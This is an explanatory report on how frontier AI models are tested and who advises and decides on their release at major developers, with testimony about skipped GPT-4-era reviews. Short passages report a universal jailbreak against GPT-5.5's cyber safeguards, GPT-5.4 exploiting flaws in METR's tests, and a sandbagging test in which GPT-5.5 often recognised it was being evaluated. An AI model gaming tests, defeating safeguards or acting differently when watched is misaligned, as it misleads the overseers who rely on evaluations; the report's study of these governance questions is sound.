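# Who tests, who advises and who decides when a frontier AI model is released

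## The steps from test results to a release decision

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability when its developer builds it. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. Before a company offers such a model to the public, its own evaluation team measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Advisers inside and outside the company comment on the results. Executives then decide whether to release the model, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it.

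The tests focus on a few ways a model could cause a disaster, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, counts a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident as severe harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation a regulator decides how often a catastrophic accident may happen. AI developers, by contrast, mostly set their own limits. They publish them in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides.

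### From a training run to a launch

While a model trains, the training team saves copies of it, called checkpoints, and passes some to the evaluation team. Early testing gives the company more time to act on the findings before launch. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly set times for testing during training, before deployment and afterwards.

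The evaluation team wants to know whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. No team can test that directly, so it relies on proxies such as exam questions about laboratory work. OpenAI begins with tests that take few resources to run on many models, and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Human experts and outside evaluators can then supply evidence that takes more time and resources to gather.

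Safeguards need separate tests, in which testers act as attackers. The safeguards include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, the filters around it and the systems that monitor for misuse. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeated the safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI describes this in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

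The evaluation team then writes a report, and most people involved after that rely on the report without working with the model themselves. Some developers want the report to become a safety case, which aviation and nuclear power have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases for frontier AI are still far off, and OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits AI at all, because a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of and may therefore create a false sense of safety.

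At OpenAI the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends a course of action, leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. Amazon's process has fewer steps. Its evaluation team reports any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders decide whether to release it. Boards tend to be involved late and indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the criteria for launching o1 and the results of its safety evaluations.

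At launch, the developer publishes a system card, called a model card by some companies, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is usually the fullest account that outsiders get. Monitoring then begins, with automated detection, human review and investigations of misuse. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI has also committed to updating a separate model report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident.

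A model's first release is often an internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use it, whether or not the public ever does. Ziosi and colleagues note that this is often true of the most advanced systems, and that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was treating research, internal deployment and external deployment as stages with separate safeguards.

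### What outsiders contribute

Companies ask outsiders to do different kinds of work, and the access outsiders need depends on the work. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI divides its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject-matter experts.

Outside evaluators need access to the model, preferably more than customers get. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safety mitigations. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read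 the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Shallower access raises the risk of a false negative, in which the tests miss a dangerous ability the model has. Testing time can also be short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

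Outside reviewers of a company's testing method need documents more than access to the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to be dangerous. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and shared outputs and details of the procedure with outside reviewers over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the reviewers recommended and published its reasons for declining the others.

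The access experts need depends on the question they are asked. Specialists who judged how much ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help a novice with biological work used a helpful-only model, a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. An outside adviser who comments on whether a launch is wise may never use the model, but needs the findings, the launch plan and enough time for an objection to affect the decision.

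Outside assessors' access to a model still depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. OpenAI offers them payment, which never depends on the result.

Since the autumn of 2026, some evaluators have worked inside the companies. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final checkpoint come too late for risks that arise during internal deployment, and reveal little about the company's own procedures. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo. According to *A Pilot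 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, with a right to explain publicly the limits of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

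### Why a score does not settle the matter

A test shows what a model did with particular tools, instructions and computing budget. Someone with better tools or more patience may get better results from the same model, so OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on capability. When the UK institute raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget it tried.

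Scores can also come out too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. OpenAI, which recounts both examples, also reports that Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it was aware of being in an alignment test. This makes the result weaker evidence than it would be if the model had not suspected a test.

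The thresholds are not firm either, because the company chooses which test score counts as "meaningful help" to a novice. OpenAI therefore relies on an overall judgement of the evidence, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. This is one way to build in a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out, although European guidance requires them.

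Even a perfect measurement of capability would not show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Whether this residual risk is tolerable is partly a question of values. There is also no agreed way to add up risks as different as a cyberattack and the slow erosion of public trust, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should block a model that is otherwise safe. The process from test results to a release decision therefore has three distinct parts. A finding is an account of what the tests showed and how far to trust it. A recommendation is a proposal for what to do about the finding. Risk acceptance means judging the residual risk tolerable and taking responsibility for it.

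### A model three points under the line

Suppose a company tests a new model on 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, and has decided beforehand that 70% correct will trigger its stronger biological safeguards. The model gets 134 right, or 67%.

The tester first estimates the uncertainty in the 67% score. If the 200 questions are a random sample of the many possible questions, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 200), or about 3.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 74%. Eight of the wrong answers were refusals. If the model had answered those eight as well as it answered the rest, it would have scored 69.8%, and if it had got all eight right, it would have scored 71%. The tester concludes that the model scored 67% in this setup and that the team cannot rule out a true ability above the line.

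An adviser considers what the company should do about that finding. A biosecurity specialist might point out that written questions don't test manual skill, where novices often fail, so the score could overstate the real danger. The specialist might still recommend switching on the stronger safeguards and delaying the launch by two weeks to repeat the test on a helpful-only version of the model.

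The executive has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking and whether to answer for it personally. Delay keeps customers waiting, a competitor may launch first, and biologists with honest purposes go without a model that would benefit them. Adopting the safeguards but skipping the extra test may be defensible, provided that the executive records it as a choice. If the file records only that the model "scored below the threshold", a finding has replaced that choice and nobody has accepted the risk.

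### Knowledge and authority in different hands

The weakness in the example is that the tester who knows about the eight refusals does not make the decision, and the executive who does may see only a one-page summary with "67%, below threshold" on it. The company can also write a full justification for the launch without mentioning that the adviser called for a delay. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as one of separate powers with no structure to connect them: the companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Some companies also barely provide for internal challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Amazon at 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

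Even so, there are good reasons to keep the roles separate. A tester who must also weigh lost revenue has a motive to interpret ambiguous results favourably, and everyone who later uses those results is then relying on figures already shaped by a commercial judgement. Testers also tend to know one kind of risk well, while a release decision requires weighing all the risks and the benefits. And when many people share a decision, each can blame the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person, not a committee, to be responsible for each consequential decision. As AI agents take over more of the research work, that person also has to do more than sign off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies list the go/no-go decisions they reserve for humans and explain how they prevent rubber-stamping.

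The main dispute is over what the people who check should be able to do when the decision's owner disagrees with them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would eventually let an outside supervisor halt certain releases, much as a "no-go" from any station holds a rocket launch. But a veto gives a company in a hurry a reason to pressure whoever holds it. As a more modest first step, they would have the company record, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it. They concede that this record would create only answerability, a duty to explain, while accountability also requires consequences for a bad explanation. They would judge the decision by what its owner knew at the time, so that an executive who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky fares better than one who ignored a warning without giving a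 reason.

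## What the companies' written rules say about who decides

The companies' written rules for release decisions differ most in how clearly they identify who accepts the risk. METR (2025) compared the frameworks and listed accountability as a common element, but only in the sense that the companies intend to have some internal and external oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic assign the decision to specific positions, and Microsoft assigns it to a group of executives. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are less specific about who decides.

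### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023. Under that version, a Preparedness team did the technical work, including the evaluations, and reported regularly to the group. Appendix B of Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, describes the decision-making process in about a page.

Under that appendix, the group oversees the framework together with the head of OpenAI's safety organisation. For each deployment the framework covers, the group reads the reports and judges how capable the model is in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, then sends OpenAI's leadership a recommendation with its reasons.

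"Leadership" here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it. A divided group can therefore send leadership a single recommendation, and Appendix B does not require it to include the minority's view.

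Leadership then accepts whatever risk remains and makes the final decision on whether to launch. One identifiable person at OpenAI therefore accepts the risk, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. But leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states this "for the avoidance of doubt" and adds that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

That line is reasonable in one respect, because a committee that can stall a decision by not finishing its work has, in practice, a veto it was never given. But the line is broader than it needs to be. Appendix B already has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the group processes a report quickly and the chair coordinates with leadership. Leadership's freedom to act alone isn't limited to urgent cases, so it also covers routine launches on a normal schedule.

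When the beta came out, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected that the structure contained no veto points. It proposed that all four groups in the chain should have to approve a potentially risky deployment, and that the advisory group should include some outside members. OpenAI adopted neither idea in version 2. The objection is strongest for decisions to proceed. Requiring all four approvals would sometimes delay a safe model, but under the present rules one person's misjudgement can release a dangerous one unless the board steps in.

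### What reaches the group

The group works from two documents. The first is the Capabilities Report, which contains the automated test results and anything that should affect how a reader interprets them. The eight refusals in the earlier example of the model that scored 67% would belong in this report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it hasn't and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

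The second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could happen and the safeguards against each. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any notable limits of the information. The group can then recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions for the launch. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible advice for any safety team, but it also encourages advisers who are unsure to choose the less disruptive recommendation.

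The group also considers what other companies have released. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The group makes the final decision on a few matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to disaster, and decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. The second power matters because a model outside the framework never goes through this chain. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, as well as internal agents that substantially extend the frontier. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant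 increase in capability.

The framework also covers a narrow range of harms. It counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with persuasion and with a model's effects on users' emotional well-being through other policies, so an adviser worried about those effects has no role in the chain that Appendix B describes.

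The group may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, and it then includes that opinion in its review. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported that OpenAI would also establish a separate Frontier Risk Council, through which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its teams. Appendix B predates the council and gives it no role in a release.

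It has also become harder for outsiders to tell who does the testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. If so, the testers report to the executive who, as Appendix B is worded, also helps the advisory group oversee the framework.

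### When leadership overrules the group

Suppose the group sees the 67% result and recommends a two-week delay, but the chief executive launches anyway. The recommendation would still be on file because, under the framework, OpenAI documents the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee could ask for a summary of the recommendation and the test results, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

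An employee who disagreed with the launch could use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which covers possible violations of the framework and problems with how the company implements it. But overruling the group is not a violation, since Appendix B permits it. The employee would need to show a breach, such as a missing report.

The public would learn less. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluation results for each category, its reasoning for the deployment decision and any other decisive context, but it reserves the right to summarise or redact. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. A system card that gave the reasons for launching but omitted the advice to wait could meet these terms, unless OpenAI regarded that advice as decisive context.

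In a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI also commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, external experts. The justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is useful because the company has to say in advance what would change its mind, but the framework does not require it to answer the group's objections one by one.

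### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive and acts on these matters mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. The board created the committee in May 2024 and included Sam Altman as a member. In September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman and made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said at the time that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until they were satisfied with its safety.

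Appendix B, written seven months later, is looser. The committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or require a different course. The appendix does not require leadership to wait for the committee before a launch, or to tell the committee when leadership has overruled the advisory group. The power to reverse a decision is much less useful after a release than before one, especially if the company has published the model's weights and cannot recall them.

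OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee on paper. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says this amounts to a right of approval, but notes that OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security" decisions.

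There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested delays twice, and that its questions and requests for data before the final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said the committee had met no pushback. This is the clearest public sign that anyone above OpenAI's chief executive has slowed a release. The testimony does not show what would happen if leadership refused, and the public does not know which models were involved or why the committee wanted more time.

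Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring but had not yet designated one. Such a committee depends heavily on what management tells it, so it matters that the rules don't require overruled recommendations to be reported.

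### A second framework and an unfinished rewrite

The section on responsibility in the Frontier Governance Framework divides the legal duties between two OpenAI companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the models in the European Union, and its board oversees systemic risk there. The section refers back to Appendix B for the decision to deploy. The people who answer to regulators may therefore be different from the person who accepted the risk.

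The document also has its own procedure for changes, which the legal department runs. The Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers or executive leadership can propose a change. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them through the usual process. The chief executive therefore has the final decision on both launches and the rules for them, subject to the board.

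Not For Private Gain regards the newer framework as a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. Its best example is that the Preparedness Framework makes the advisory group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, while the newer framework mentions the group mostly as a source of recommendations. The campaign also contrasts the older framework's commitment to outside testing with a "may" in the newer one, but this example is weaker because the older commitment applies only if OpenAI deems the testing warranted and finds it available and feasible. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

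OpenAI is now revising that framework. In August 2026, after its tests could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest cyber threshold, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be the latest full account OpenAI has published of who decides.

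One change from August alters who can stop a model's activity during training. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This lets the staff closest to the evidence order a pause while they are still in doubt, whereas the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive when there is doubt about a release.

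### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the decision jointly to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from May 2025, staff sent them a capability report and, where a model needed stronger protection, a safeguards report. The two officials then determined whether the model was below the relevant threshold or the safeguards were adequate, and settled any questions about deployment.

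Anthropic's policy required anyone who decided to go ahead with a release to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it, along with the underlying report, comments from internal teams and any outside feedback. An adviser's objection would therefore reach people above the chief executive while they still had time to respond. OpenAI's Appendix B has no equivalent rule. But Anthropic's policy included no procedure for the board or the Trust to block the release, so the board would have had to rely on its ordinary authority over executives.

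Anthropic created the Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company could elect some of its directors, and in time a majority. The Trust's influence over a particular release is therefore mostly indirect. It can help choose a board that takes safety seriously, but under the 2025 policy it only received the decision and the papers.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions, oversaw the policy's implementation, interpreted it where it was unclear and received reports that the company had broken it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took over the role in October 2024. Decisions seem to have needed the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's, although the policy did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed. The same person also approved releases and received any complaints about them.

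Anthropic partly dealt with that conflict through its reporting channel. Staff could report possible noncompliance to the officer anonymously, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer could go to a board member. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels internally and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It published the revised policy in March (Anthropic, 2026).

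The company has also published some of its own lapses. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. As part of its remedy, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. That may well be right, but it also shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by giving itself more time.

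### What changed in Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy. The question that executives have to answer changed more.

The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Executives now have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, given that competitors may be less careful.

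That judgement may be more realistic than a fixed rule, but it is much harder for an outsider to check. An outsider can use a test score to dispute the claim that a model is below a threshold, but not the claim that releasing the model leaves the world better off. Anthropic already found the older threshold judgements difficult. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

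To make up for the added discretion, Anthropic regularly publishes redacted risk reports that explain its reasoning on whether the risks of training or deploying its models are worth taking. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company concluded from a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Publishing this reasoning gives readers more to examine than test results and a conclusion alone would.

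The Trust gained some powers as well. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it can request outside review of a risk report, it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. Anthropic did not list a power to stop a release among these additions. In version 3.1, the company had made explicit that it can pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require a pause. This leaves the decision to management and gives nobody else a right to insist on such a pause.

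Anthropic does not present this arrangement as ideal. In version 3.4 of its rules, it suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. For AI that could automate large parts of research, it recommends internal controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff use its models. Both proposals would limit the discretion that Anthropic's executives now have.

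### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft comes closest to naming a decision-maker. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send the capability assessments to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, with a recommendation on deployment. The recommendation must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft does not specify what happens when the staff who wrote the assessment disagree with the recommendation.

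Google DeepMind relies on committees. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. Google DeepMind gives as examples its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, general release has to wait until the appropriate body judges the safety case adequate, so on paper a committee can block the release. But Google DeepMind does not say which council prevails if they disagree, who sits on them, or whether a senior executive can overrule them. A later reading of the framework, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, lists risk acceptance as a separate step after the assessment of residual risk.

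Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, research and product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from several disciplines where needed. "A leadership team" can then ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta does not identify the members of that team. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk, but it names no person or body that approves a release.

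After a release goes wrong at OpenAI or Anthropic, an investigator would know whose decision to ask about and which reports that person should have received. At Meta or xAI, the investigator would first have to find out who decided. The table shows each company's decision chain as its documents describe it. "Not stated" means that the information is not in the framework itself, though the company may have unpublished internal rules.

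| Company and document | Who tests | Who advises | Who appoints the advisers | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What happens to an overruled recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's safety researchers; outsiders where OpenAI sees a need | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts if the group asks | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate | The board; since October 2025 its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | OpenAI records it, and staff can request a summary; no duty to publish it |
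| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | Anthropic's teams | Internal teams and outside experts | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general authority | Feedback goes to the board and the Trust before release; no duty to publish it |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Anthropic's teams | Outside reviewers of risk reports, among others | Anthropic chooses the reviewers and the Trust approves them | Executives, under governance rules similar to those of 2025 | The board, through its general authority | Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in risk reports, with redactions |
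| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind's teams | Internal councils | Not stated | The "appropriate" governance body | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft's teams, with outside experts where appropriate | Staff who write the deployment recommendation | Not stated | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Meta's teams, with outside experts where appropriate | Research and product teams; reviewers from several disciplines | Not stated | An unnamed leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |
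| xAI, August 2025 | xAI's teams | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

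## GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2022 to 2024: internal checks skipped or shortened

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before its Preparedness Framework existed, and GPT-4o in May 2024, under the framework's first version. It has since changed its rules, and a lapse in 2022 is weak evidence about how it would handle a launch today. But former executives and directors have testified under oath about some of these events, which is rare for release decisions.

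The testimony comes from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) described thousands of newly unsealed pages, including partial depositions of most of the main figures. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict did not settle whether anyone had skipped a safety review. Some witnesses were repeating what colleagues had told them, so that testimony is second-hand, though given under oath. The other accounts come mostly from people who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

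### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review their most capable models before release. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in her deposition that the Deployment Safety Board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy because nobody had a clear-cut way to test them for safety.

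In late 2022, Microsoft tested the then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the test took place before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. It is unclear whether Campbell knew of the test at the time or learned of it later.

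The unsworn account of how OpenAI's directors learned of the test comes from Keach Hagey's March 2025 reporting for the Wall Street Journal, which relied heavily on unnamed sources. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relayed that Altman sat through a board meeting without mentioning the test. Hagey reported that an OpenAI employee then stopped one of the independent directors in the hallway and told them that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval. She also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one.

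Microsoft ran the service, so it held the results of the Indian test. It had gone ahead with the test without the joint board's required approval. No penalty for Microsoft has become public, and within months it had opened the new Bing to users around the world. But OpenAI's directors counted the episode among the warning signs that led them to dismiss Altman.

In OpenAI's defence, the breach was Microsoft's, and a limited trial of a search engine was unlikely to cause a disaster. Altman's silence is damaging only if he knew that the approval was missing. Still, the episode exposed a design flaw, because the joint board could review only what the companies brought to it, and OpenAI's directors had no independent way to learn that a review had not happened.

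### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. Because GPT-4 was already on the market, people inside the company could reasonably disagree about whether the new version needed its own review.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, and other coverage of the trial. Murati had compared Altman's account with that of Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman was supposedly passing on, and found that the two differed. She then had the board review the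 model, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

If Murati is right, GPT-4 Turbo did get its review, and the complaint against Altman is that he misrepresented what the lawyers had said. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further when he asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption that there was no review.

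Before the board dismissed Altman, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that included the accusation. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to the Deployment Safety Board. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that every screenshot in that section had come from Murati. He had never asked Kwon about it. He said secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He did not know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo or, in hindsight, whether Altman had opposed a review.

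Another former director, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman had misstated the legal department's position. The memo, McCauley's testimony and Murati's testimony probably all come from a single source, which is what Murati heard from Altman and Kwon. Murati is a good witness to those conversations, but the lawyer asked only about her understanding, and an honest mix-up between Altman and Kwon would have looked much the same to her as a deliberate misstatement.

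Murati therefore had the evidence of the conflicting accounts, and she sought the joint board's approval when she could not rely on what Altman had told her. OpenAI then launched the model. The consequence for Altman was his removal by the directors, who had Sutskever's memo when they made that decision.

Whether an update needs its own review remained open under the later rules. In 2025, security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1, another update. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI responded that its framework focuses on deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not cover.

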